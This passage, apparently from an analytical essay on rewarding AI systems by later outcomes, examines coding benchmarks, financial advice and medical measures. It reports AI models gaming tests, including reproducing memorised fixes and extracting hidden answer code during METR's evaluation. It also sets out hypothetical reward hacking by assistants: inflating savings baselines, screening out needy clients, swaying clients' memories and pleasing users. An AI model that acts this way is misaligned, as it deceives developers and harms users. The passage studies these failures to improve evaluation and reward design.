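In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description didn't mention, so a working fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't cover. For example, the tests for one problem in a mathematics library covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

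Tests like these penalize good code and favor models that have already seen the answer. GPT‑5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. A model might therefore pass by reproducing a fix it had already seen instead of working out how to repair the bug.

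OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human-supervised AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

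A test that checks too little is the most important flaw for gaming, because a model can then earn full reward for a partial repair. The engineers named this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories.

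A bad test does not improve with time alone. For example, a test that omits gift cards will still omit them next year unless someone who has used the program discovers the fault and adds the missing case.

### Three scores for one model

Cheating can also leave evaluators unable to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

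| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting an attempt in which the model cheated as a failure may understate what it could have done honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

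In training, discarding the cheating that a developer detects would repeat Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls. Suppose an undetected cheat earns +1 and the developer catches half of all cheats. If it discards those, cheating earns 0.5 on average. If it counts them as failures at −1, cheating earns 0, which still beats the −0.6 for an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success. With these rewards, cheating stops paying only when

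share of cheats caught > 1 − chance of honest success

For this task, the developer has to catch more than 80% of cheats, or make the penalty larger.

Waiting could help most with software, because code that only fools the tests is likely to fail when somebody relies on it. If the developer catches 50% of cheats at once and another 35% after some months of use, the total of 85% passes the 80% threshold. An immediate reward would have taught the model to cheat on this task, but a delayed one would not, as long as a user runs the code and the developer can link the failure to the attempt.

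### Code that passes the tests but not the review

An expert can find some of these faults without waiting. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes to them, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, meaning accept it into the project, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written it.

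The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

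Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which matter to the code's maintainers but perhaps not to a shop owner who wants correct invoices. Other rejections were more serious because the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR suggests the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed developers down in its early-2025 trial.

The comparison disadvantages the models because they had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have done so too. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and newer models may do better.

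The low acceptance rate for human changes shows how much a review depends on the reviewer. A review is an expert's opinion, like a second mechanic's, rather than a record of what happened. A model trained on such reviews could learn to write code that merely looks careful. Still, a maintainer is harder to mislead about code than the shop owner, and she can give her opinion the same day.

### How long AI-written code lasts

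Open-source projects keep their code's history, so researchers can track each line from when it is added until a later commit (a saved set of changes) alters or deletes it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, did this for 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They compared lines from commits that carried an AI agent's name with lines from people's commits in the same projects.

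Lines of code written by agents changed at 1.11 times the rate of lines written by people (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so neither clearly lasted longer. But bug fixes changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate of people's lines (confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A developer who rewarded code only for how long it lasted would have missed this difference.

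Most changes to a line of code are made for reasons other than fixing an error. By the end of the study, later commits had altered or deleted 24% of the agents' lines, often to add features or reorganize the code. If a model is rewarded when its code persists, it loses as much reward when the project's needs change as when the code was faulty.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects and found more evidence that persistence depends on where the code is. They tried to predict which files would change again after an agent worked on them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on a file's size and recent history scored 0.78, and those based on the words in its code scored 0.70. A model could therefore raise its persistence score by putting new code in files that people rarely change.

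Early persistence is also weak evidence that code will last. Within two weeks, later commits had changed about 10% of people's lines and 8% to 12% of agents' lines, depending on the type of agent. Half of the lines that changed lasted 40 days or more, and feedback collected within an hour would miss almost all of the changes.

Rahman and colleagues found no sign that projects replace agents' code sooner than people's. When they gave every merged contribution equal weight, agents' lines changed at 0.83 times the human rate, but when they gave every line equal weight, the difference was no longer significant. They show why the weighting matters with an invented project of 100 contributions. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. So 91% of the lines changed, but only 1% of the contributions did. A company that rewards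 code that persists has to choose between the same weightings, and rewarding each surviving line encourages long programs.

Their follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), varies nine such choices across 88 analyses. Code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, changed at an estimated 0.90 times the rate of human code when they counted lines, 1.19 times when they counted contributions and 1.56 times when they counted blocks of adjacent lines. One contribution contained 42% of Devin's lines. Few of the differences remained significant once Rahman and colleagues accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in nearly all the estimates.

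The follow-up also casts some doubt on the higher rate of bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. When they used keyword rules to identify fixes, agents' lines needed fixing at 0.68 times the human rate. When they used language models, the rate was 1.37 times the human one. Neither result was statistically significant. The language models agreed with human labels much better than the keyword rules did, and Xia and Miller's own classifier agreed closely with a person on a sample of 100 commits. Agents' code may well need more fixes, but the two studies together don't establish that it does.

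Project habits also seem to matter. In Xia and Miller's data, for each additional 10 percentage points of contributions that a project merged without review, the rate at which agents' lines changed relative to people's was about 6% higher. Projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways, so the missing review isn't necessarily the cause. Either way, a model could earn a lower score for the same code because of who uses the model.

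An agent that maintains its own code can also directly affect how long that code lasts, because it decides whether its earlier lines stay. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to lines written by agents. In Rahman and colleagues' older data, people made 88% of the commits that changed agents' code. If agents take over more of this work, the code's persistence will no longer be independent of the system that the developer is rewarding.

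Faults that people find in use are a better basis for a delayed reward, but they are rare. After 180 days, 96% of the agents' lines in Xia and Miller's study had not needed a bug fix. A developer would also need logs of how often the code ran, because six months without a fix is good evidence that a program works if someone uses it every day, but almost none if nobody has opened it.

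## Money: whether the advice saved or earned anything

Banks record every payment, whether or not anyone is looking for a fault, so financial records are more complete than records of code. With a customer's permission, a developer can look up the balance on any date and see the same figure the customer sees. But crediting an adviser with a saving also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the advice, which bank statements don't show. Balances also change with wages, prices and markets, which no adviser controls.

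### How much of a lower bill is a saving

Suppose an assistant tells a household to switch energy supplier. The household paid $1,800 last year and pays $1,600 this year, so its bill has fallen by $200. But prices fell for everyone, and the household would have paid $150 less even if it had stayed put. The saving is

bill without the advice − bill with the advice = $1,650 − $1,600 = $50

The $1,600 is on the household's statement, but the $1,650 is an estimate that assumes the household would have kept its old supplier and used the same amount of energy. If it had been about to switch anyway, the advice saved nothing.

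A developer who rewards the whole $200 credits the advice with four times what it saved, but the extra $150 is the same for every household, so it cancels out when the developer compares two assistants' advice in the same year. The assistant can game the reward if it can influence the estimate of what the household would have paid without the advice, or which households the developer counts.

### Inflating the baseline and choosing the clients

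A developer measures a saving against a figure called the baseline. An assistant could inflate the baseline using only genuine bills. If the household's coldest quarter cost $600, the assistant could multiply that by four, get a baseline of $2,400 a year and report a saving of $800. A shopping assistant could similarly use list prices as baselines. If it recommends a $900 television marked down from $1,400, it can claim to have saved the customer $500, even if another shop sells the set for $850. Rewarding that claim would push the assistant toward recommending goods with inflated list prices.

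Timing can inflate a baseline too. An unusually high bill is often followed by a more normal one, so an assistant that gives advice right after a high bill will seem to have lowered the next one.

An assistant rewarded for the growth in its clients' savings can increase its reward by choosing its clients, even when every baseline is honest. Suppose one client, who has just paid off her car, would save $3,000 this year on her own and $3,100 with the assistant's help. Another, who is in debt, would save nothing on his own and $900 with help. The assistant gets more than three times as much reward for helping her, although its help adds nine times as much to his savings. It could avoid having him as a client without refusing him, since a long list of questions about his debts might make him give up before he connected his bank account. His result would then be missing. Hospitals can improve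 their figures in a similar way by treating healthier patients.

A developer can prevent most of this by fixing the baseline before the assistant gives any advice, deciding by chance which households get the advice, and counting every household it assigned, including those that gave up. For energy bills, such a trial need not be large. If the yearly change in a household's bill typically varies by about $200 around the average, a $50 saving equals two standard errors with

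2 × (2 × 200 ÷ 50)² = 128

households in each group. The fall in prices affects both groups equally, so nobody has to estimate it.

### What investors remember earning

Investors usually have statements showing how their investments performed, but they may have to answer a follow-up question from memory. Goetzmann and Peles (1997), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Mutual Fund Investors*, asked people about the funds they held. According to The Irish Times' *Dodgy memories lead to dodgy investments*, one group overestimated its fund's return by 6.22 percentage points. The medical news site HCPLive describes what seems to be the same group as architects recalling the previous year's return on their pension plans. They also thought they had beaten the market by about 5% more than they had.

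In *If My Super Fund Performed Poorly, I'd Change* (Phillips, 2020), investors said they would leave a bad fund after two years. When the researchers asked why they had held bad funds for longer, the investors remembered those funds as performing better than they actually had. An investor who remembers a fund that way has no reason to leave it, or to give a low score to the person who recommended it.

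*Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Walters and Fernbach, 2021) compared investors' memories with their statements in more detail. In the first study, 411 American investors recalled the two stocks that had affected their portfolios most in 2019, then opened their statements and answered again. In the second, 144 investors did the same for their ten most important trades in the first half of 2020.

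| What investors reported | Average return from memory | Average return from statements |
|---|---|---|
| Most important stock, 2019 | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| Second most important stock, 2019 | 40.6% | 33.5% |
| Ten most important trades, early 2020 | 29.6% | 21.6% |

The second study measured two kinds of error separately. For the trades they remembered, investors recalled an average return of 30.6%, while their statements showed 27.0%. They also forgot 39.7% of their losing trades and 29.9% of their winning ones. Forgetting can distort an average even if the investor remembers the other trades correctly. If an investor makes ten trades of the same size, and seven gain 20% while three lose 20%, the average return is 8%. An investor who forgets one of the losses will put it at about 11%.

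These returns cover the trades that mattered most, not whole portfolios. The investors read the figures off their own statements, and in the first study Walters and Fernbach checked the statements of only two people. They also say they can't fully rule out that some investors were boasting when they answered from memory.

An older survey found that investors' memories could be almost useless for telling good results from bad. In *Why inexperienced investors do not learn*, Glaser and Weber asked 215 customers of an online broker what percentage of the broker's other customers had earned higher returns over the four years to December 2000. The correlation between their answers and their actual rankings was −0.01, according to CXO Advisory, a site that summarizes investment research. If advisers had been rewarded based on those answers, those whose clients did well would have scored no higher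 than the rest.

### Looking at the statement

In their third study, Walters and Fernbach tested whether looking up past returns corrects investors' views. They recruited 366 people through online investment forums and randomly assigned half to look up the returns on the two stocks that had affected their portfolios most in 2018. The other half looked up the two sectors of the economy they had invested in most.

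Participants who had looked up their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year, compared with 9.2 points in the other group. They also planned fewer trades. A few participants would receive $500 to invest for three months and pay a $1 fee for each trade they signed up for. The group that had looked up returns wanted 13.2 trades a month, or about $40 in fees over the three months, while the other group wanted 16.4, or about $49.

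About 87% of each group said they had opened their financial statements, so the difference came from what they read there. As with the programmers' time logs, access to the record isn't enough, and a follow-up has to show the client the relevant return.

Participants who looked up two returns also kept much of their optimism. They still recalled earning 11.0% on all their stocks in 2018, compared with 15.8% in the other group, although the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell that year. The study covered people's views of their own prospects, so it doesn't show how much a statement would change their rating of an adviser.

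### Why it matters who chose the investment

According to the Irish Times, investors in the 1997 survey who could choose their fund manager overestimated their returns by 8.58 points, compared with 2.36 points for those who couldn't. Those who could choose were also more likely to say they were satisfied with the manager. Investors weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

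In *Investor Memory* (2021), Goedker, Jiao and Smeets tested whether choosing an investment affects how people remember its returns. Participants could invest in a safe asset or a stock. The stock was either good, with a 60% chance of rising each time, or bad, with a 40% chance, and participants didn't know which. They then watched a series of returns. A week later, people who had chosen the stock remembered too many gains and too few losses, and were too willing to invest in it again. People who hadn't chosen their investment, or had only watched the returns, did not show this bias.

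This gives an assistant a way to influence later ratings without changing anyone's returns. If it picks a fund for a client, she may remember the result fairly accurately. If it instead offers her three funds and describes that one most warmly, she may pick it, feel that the decision was hers and remember a better result. Clients' recollections would then favor the second approach even though the returns were the same.

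Letting the client choose could also protect the assistant from blame. The Irish Times describes another paper, *Looking for Someone to Blame* (2014), which found that investors tend to hold losing stocks they picked themselves but sell losing funds, where they can blame the manager. There are good reasons to let people make their own decisions about money, so a developer wouldn't want to train the assistant to stop letting clients choose. The developer could instead take the return from the account statement and ask the client separately whether she felt in control.

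### Advice that suits the client's beliefs or the adviser's fees

Advice can also be checked before anyone knows how the investment turns out. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to present different portfolios to human financial advisers. Some auditors appeared to be chasing returns by buying whatever had recently done well, a mistake that can earn an adviser fees. Others held a lot of stock in one company or a well-diversified portfolio of index funds, which follow a whole market and charge very little. Advisers had less to gain from leaving these portfolios alone.

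The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees for a manager to pick the investments, even when the client already had a good low-fee portfolio.

Advisers could please the clients who chased returns and earn fees by giving the same advice, so that result can't show which motive mattered. With the index-fund clients, an adviser who only wanted to please them would have praised what they already held, so the push toward expensive funds suggests that fees influenced the advice. An AI system trained on clients' ratings, with no share in the fees, might make a different mistake and approve of both the sensible portfolio and the reckless one. A developer could test this by running the same audit on a chatbot with scripted clients.

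Schoar told the US House oversight committee that honest advisers might struggle to compete for poorly informed customers, because rivals can attract these customers with exaggerated claims. Training on immediate ratings would put an honest assistant at the same disadvantage.

The audit measured what advisers recommended, not what clients later earned, but a recommendation is strong evidence of what a client will lose to fees. If a client invests $100,000 in a fund that returns 6% a year after a small fee, she will have about $321,000 in 20 years. In a similar fund that charges one percentage point more, she will have about $265,000. An expert can see the difference in fees on the day of the advice, but it may take lifetimes of returns to tell whether the more expensive manager was worth it.

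### Why investment returns take so long to judge

Suppose an adviser really does earn clients 2 percentage points a year more than a benchmark, such as a market index. In any one year, an account's return typically varies by 15 points around that average. The average over n years then has a standard error of 15 ÷ √n, and for the 2-point advantage to equal two standard errors, the developer needs

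n = (2 × 15 ÷ 2)² = 225 years

of one account, if each year is independent of the others. Even then, the measured advantage would fall short of two standard errors half the time. Having an 80% chance of passing that mark takes about 450 years.

Over the periods a developer might wait, luck affects returns more than the adviser's skill does. The good adviser has about a 55% chance of beating the benchmark in the first year. Over ten years the chance rises to 66%, so about one time in three the client would still have done better with the index. Even if the client sees her full record and scores the adviser strictly by it, the score will often be wrong.

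A developer with many customers can pool data from their accounts. If the accounts were independent, 225 of them would provide as much evidence in one year as a single account does in 225 years. But customers of the same assistant probably hold similar investments. Measuring returns against a benchmark removes the effect of the overall market, but if the assistant favors technology companies, a bad year for technology still hurts all its customers at once.

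If the returns of any two accounts, measured against the benchmark, have a correlation of ρ, the average over N accounts in one year has a standard error of

15 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

With ρ at 0.2 and 225 accounts, that is 6.8 points, and the developer needs about 46 years of data. At that correlation, no number of accounts can provide more evidence than five independent ones, because the variation they share doesn't average out. A million accounts would shorten the time needed only to 45 years.

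Randomly assigning customers to two versions of the assistant cancels out shocks that affect both groups equally, as it did with energy prices, but not shocks that affect the groups differently because their advice differed. If one version recommends more technology stocks than the other, a single good year for technology could make that version look better for reasons that won't last.

Noise like this isn't gaming, but a developer who trains on one year's returns would be reinforcing whichever bets happened to pay off.

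### Realized gains and hidden risk

A reward based on realized gains, the profits clients have made on investments they have sold, leaves out losses on investments they still hold. A developer might prefer this measure because clients already have the money. Suppose a client buys ten stocks for $1,000 each. Five rise to $1,200 and five fall to $800, so overall she has neither gained nor lost. If the assistant tells her to sell the five that rose and keep the rest, her realized gain is $1,000, and the $1,000 loss isn't counted until she sells the others.

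*Disposed to be Overconfident* (2025) explains that investors sell winners more readily than losers and also remember gains more readily than losses, so those who judge themselves by realized gains overestimate how well they have done. The paper finds that investors with higher net realized gains rank their own abilities higher, though it doesn't establish that the gains cause the confidence. Rewarding an assistant for realized gains would give it an incentive to encourage clients to sell winners and hold losers. The developer can avoid this by valuing the whole account at current prices, including investments the client hasn't sold.

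Current prices don't reveal a risk that has yet to cause a loss, however. An investor can sell other people insurance against a market crash, collecting a payment every year and owing a large sum if the crash comes. Suppose this strategy beats the benchmark by 3 points in 19 years out of 20 and trails it by 80 points in the other. Its average is

(19 × 3 − 80) ÷ 20 = −1.15 points a year

so clients would do better with the index. But there is a 77% chance that five years will pass without a crash, and a 60% chance that ten will. Until then the account beats the benchmark every year by the same amount, and the usual calculation of standard error would treat the advantage as certain.

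Pooling results across clients exposes the risk early if their losses are independent. If each of 1,000 clients faced a separate 5% chance of disaster, about 50 would suffer one in the first year, and the average reward would already be negative. But a crash hits all the clients at once, so there is a 95% chance that every client will be 3 points ahead after the first year. Training on that data would reinforce the advice to sell insurance before any loss had lowered its score.

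Waiting does help here, because each extra year is another chance for the crash to happen, but few developers could wait long enough. A quicker method is to calculate how much the client's current holdings would lose if the market fell by, say, 40%. That calculation relies on an expert's choice of scenario, and an assistant trained against one scenario might learn to favor risks that the scenario leaves out. The developer would need to vary the scenarios and keep them hidden from the assistant.

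Within weeks, researchers testing AI advisers could measure the fees clients agree to pay, how widely they spread their money and how much they could lose in a crash. They could also ask the same clients how satisfied they were and check whether the adviser they liked best led to better choices, as Liang and colleagues did for shoppers.

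## Health: symptoms that patients report and outcomes that instruments record

Medical researchers have tested patients' judgments of treatments by giving the same people treatments that work and treatments that don't, then comparing what they reported with what an instrument measured. Patients seem better placed to judge a treatment than investors are to remember their returns, because patients feel the effects directly. Someone with asthma, for example, should be able to tell whether an inhaler has helped.

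### Four treatments for the same patients

*Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) compared an inhaler containing albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, with an inhaler containing no drug, fake acupuncture, and no treatment. The study used a crossover design, in which each patient goes through all four conditions on different days and so serves as their own comparison.

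The 46 patients had all responded to albuterol in an earlier test. Each received the four treatments in random order over four visits, three to seven days apart. They then repeated this twice in new random orders, for 12 visits in total. Before each visit they stopped taking airway-opening drugs for at least 8 hours, or 24 hours for the long-acting kind. Seven patients dropped out, leaving 39.

At every visit, staff measured how much air the patient could force out in one second (FEV1), before the treatment and every 20 minutes for two hours afterward. Patients also scored their improvement from 0 to 10 and guessed whether the treatment was real. The researchers converted the improvement scores to percentages.

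| Treatment | Average rise in FEV1 | How often FEV1 rose by at least 12% | Improvement reported | Believed the treatment was genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 77% | 50% | 73% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 24% | 45% | 66% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 20% | 46% | 85% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 18% | 21% | – |

Lung function rose by about 7% with no treatment, and neither placebo produced a statistically significantly larger rise. But patients reported far more improvement with both placebos than with no treatment, and albuterol's 5-point lead over the placebo inhaler in those reports could have been due to chance.

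### What a system would learn from each measure

Suppose an AI system recommends one of these four treatments and a developer rewards it based on the change in FEV1. Albuterol ranks first, and the other three are effectively tied for last. Albuterol raises FEV1 by 13 points more than no treatment does, while the placebo inhaler provides 3% of that benefit and sham acupuncture less than 2%.

Patients reported 83% as much benefit from the placebo inhaler as from albuterol, and 86% as much from sham acupuncture. They reported much less improvement with no treatment. A system trained on these reports would learn to recommend some treatment over none, but it would learn little about which treatment opens the airways. If a practitioner's warmer manner added 5 points to the score for sham acupuncture, the system would prefer it to the drug.

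Wechsler and colleagues describe a trial of 610 asthma patients in which some heard an optimistic description of their treatment. Among patients who received a placebo, the optimistic description improved the symptoms they reported but not their lung function. Among those who received montelukast, a real asthma drug, it changed neither. A system that is rewarded for improving reported symptoms, and can choose both the treatment and how to describe it, might therefore gain most by describing an inert treatment optimistically.

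Wechsler and colleagues conclude that these patients, who had two hours to notice how they were breathing, couldn't reliably detect the drug's effect. Having a few more weeks may not help. In *A randomized, controlled, crossover study in patients with mild and moderate asthma*, 74 patients had ten weekly sessions of real acupuncture and ten of sham, in one order or the other. In the group that began with sham, patients reported less coughing, wheezing and breathlessness after the sham sessions, but their peak flow, a measure of how fast a person can blow air out, improved after the real ones. No group went untreated, so some of these changes may simply reflect the passage of time.

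The self-reports in the albuterol trial have weaknesses too. Nobody had validated the scale, it couldn't record worsening symptoms, and the researchers didn't ask about symptoms before each treatment. Patients who got no treatment knew they were getting none, which may have lowered their scores. Wechsler and colleagues doubt that patients were just being polite, because patients reported some improvement even after no treatment. But politeness could still have raised the scores for the other three conditions. The trial covered only short-term responses in people with mild to moderate asthma.

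### When the patient's report is the right measure

Whether the placebos' extra 24 or 25 points are an error or a benefit depends on the goal of treatment. *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, gives two goals for asthma treatment: better lung function and relief from distress. A spirometer, the device that measures FEV1, can show whether lung function has improved. A patient who reports better lung function when the spirometer shows no change is mistaken about her lungs, but she may still feel less distressed.

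FEV1 is also a marker, a measurement that stands in for something people care about more, such as staying out of the hospital. Wechsler and colleagues say that emergency visits and quality of life may matter more to patients and doctors than lung readings. Science-Based Medicine's *Asthma placebo and how not to kill your patients* points out that asthma involves inflammation, which can cause lasting damage, as well as tightening of the airways. Albuterol relaxes the airway muscles within minutes but does little for the inflammation, which steroid inhalers reduce over days or weeks. An assistant rewarded for FEV1 measured two hours later would always recommend albuterol and never learn to suggest the steroid.

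A treatment can improve a marker and still harm patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

Waiting for the real outcome avoids this mistake but takes more patients and more time. Suppose 5% of asthma patients need emergency care in a year and a preventive inhaler would halve that. A developer would have to follow about 460 patients in each group for the year for the difference to equal two standard errors. The albuterol trial found a large difference in FEV1 with only 39 people in a few weeks. A developer could train on the marker in the meantime, but should check it against emergency visits as the records arrive.

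A patient's report of pain measures the outcome itself. Things a phone can record, such as steps walked or painkillers taken, are less direct measures, though a developer worried about placebo effects might prefer them. A patient may walk more because her back hurts less or because the assistant told her to ignore the pain. Rewarding lower painkiller use would favor an assistant that persuades people to put up with pain. A more sophisticated instrument would not remove the difficulty, because researchers have to compare its readings with what people say they feel to find out whether it tracks pain. Its readings therefore can't show that those people are wrong about their pain.

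The same is true of much of irritable bowel syndrome. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes the subjective nature of its symptoms as a possible limitation of a placebo trial. Subjective symptoms do make it harder to tell whether patients feel better or are just being polite. But a patient who seeks treatment for cramps wants fewer cramps, and a normal instrument reading wouldn't help her if they continued.

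A developer can make pain reports harder to game without replacing them. Someone other than the assistant can ask how much pain the patient is in now, and the developer can compare the answers between randomly assigned versions of the assistant. Asking again later also helps. A patient who takes a strong opioid may report little pain that night, but a second report six months later, along with a record of whether the patient has become dependent, could lead to a very different assessment of the treatment.

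### Satisfied patients and their survival

Hospitals and insurers also ask patients to rate their doctors, which is closer to rating a chatbot. American health plans use these ratings to help set doctors' pay. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened to patients who gave high and low ratings. In a national survey, 51,946 adults rated their care from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers followed their spending and hospital use into the next year, and checked death records for 36,428 of them over an average of 3.9 years.

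The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Their death rate was 26% higher, with a confidence interval from 5% to 53%. These figures adjust for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier use of care and other factors.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do little good and occasionally cause harm. They cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to provide such services, including advanced scans for new back pain. Training an AI assistant on user satisfaction would similarly reward it for agreeing to users' requests.

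The finding on deaths is less certain. Brenda Sirovich, a physician who wrote a response to the study, was concerned that the 26% excess in deaths far exceeded the effects on more immediate outcomes, such as the 12% excess in hospital admissions. The MetaFilter discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction* quotes her. If unnecessary treatment were killing people, we would expect a larger difference in how much treatment patients received.

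Another possible explanation is that sicker patients, who die sooner, like their doctors better because they depend on them more. Fenton and colleagues tested this by excluding patients based on two criteria, poor health and three or more chronic diseases, though their wording leaves unclear whether patients had to meet both to be excluded or just one. The excess mortality among the most satisfied patients rose to 44%. These patients had also described themselves as healthier.

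Many of the same researchers studied the question again in 92,952 people, with a shorter follow-up of two years. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for factors such as age, sex, income and insurance. After they also adjusted for self-reported health, the most satisfied quarter had 1.57 times the odds of dying (interval 1.25 to 1.98), though the link appeared only in women.

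The adjustment itself might produce such a link. Suppose two women are equally ill, but one rates more generously. She calls her health "very good" and gives her doctor a ten, while the other calls her health "good" and gives a seven. Adjusting for self-rated health compares the generous woman with other people who said "very good", most of whom are healthier than she is. Generous raters would then die more often than their self-rated health predicts, and the analysis would link their deaths to satisfaction. However, the result did not weaken when Jerant and colleagues also adjusted for smoking, chronic diseases and use of care. They suggest that something about the most satisfied women may raise their risk, in which case the care that pleased them would not be the cause.

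Other research supports the opposite conclusion. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review, reports that better patient experiences are associated with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and less use of care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites an earlier review of 55 studies in which 77% of results linked good experiences to safe and effective care, 22% showed no link and under 1% showed a negative one. (One study in 55 would be nearly 2%, so the percentages probably count individual results.) *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* reports that counties with worse-rated facilities had higher death rates.

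A developer can't learn from this evidence what happens once ratings become a reward. Satisfied patients could be healthier on average today because good doctors tend to be both skilled and kind, but doctors paid for satisfaction could still start ordering useless scans. The *Primer* notes that researchers can't ethically assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied. But they could randomly choose which doctors' pay depends on ratings and compare what happens to the patients in each group. A developer could run the equivalent experiment by training one version of an AI system on satisfaction and another without it.

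Satisfaction surveys do have a proper use. Ron Hays, who co-wrote the 2014 review, argues that patients are the best or only source of information on some aspects of care. For example, a patient knows whether a doctor's explanation made sense to her, but she is a much poorer judge of whether she needed a scan.

### Surgeons who turned patients away

Survival seems a safer basis for reward than satisfaction, since a surgeon can't improve it by persuading patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart. The cards listed death rates for each hospital and later for each surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

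Studies of New York's report cards found dramatic improvements in care but looked only at patients who had the operation. In a survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 100 healthier patients and 100 sicker ones. After surgery, 2% of the healthier patients would die and 10% of the sicker ones would, but 20% of the sicker patients would die without it.

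| | Operates on everyone | Turns away 50 of the sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 12 of 200 | 7 of 150 |
| Death rate on the report card | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| Deaths among those turned away | – | 10 of 50 |
| Total deaths | 12 | 17 |

The hospital's published record improves even though five more people die, and every entry in it is accurate. The report card does not record the outcomes of the ten patients who die without surgery.

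Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* by studying elderly heart-attack patients across the United States, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose which patients arrive. They used data from 1987 to 1994 to compare how trends changed in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards were introduced with how they changed in other states.

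Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards led surgeons to do more bypass operations and to shift them from sicker patients to healthier ones. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals also gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Patients did end up at hospitals better suited to their condition, but Dranove and colleagues conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their estimate assumes that nothing else changed in the two states at the same time that would have affected heart patients differently.

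The report cards already used risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's results with what one would expect for her patients. A common form is

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average death rate

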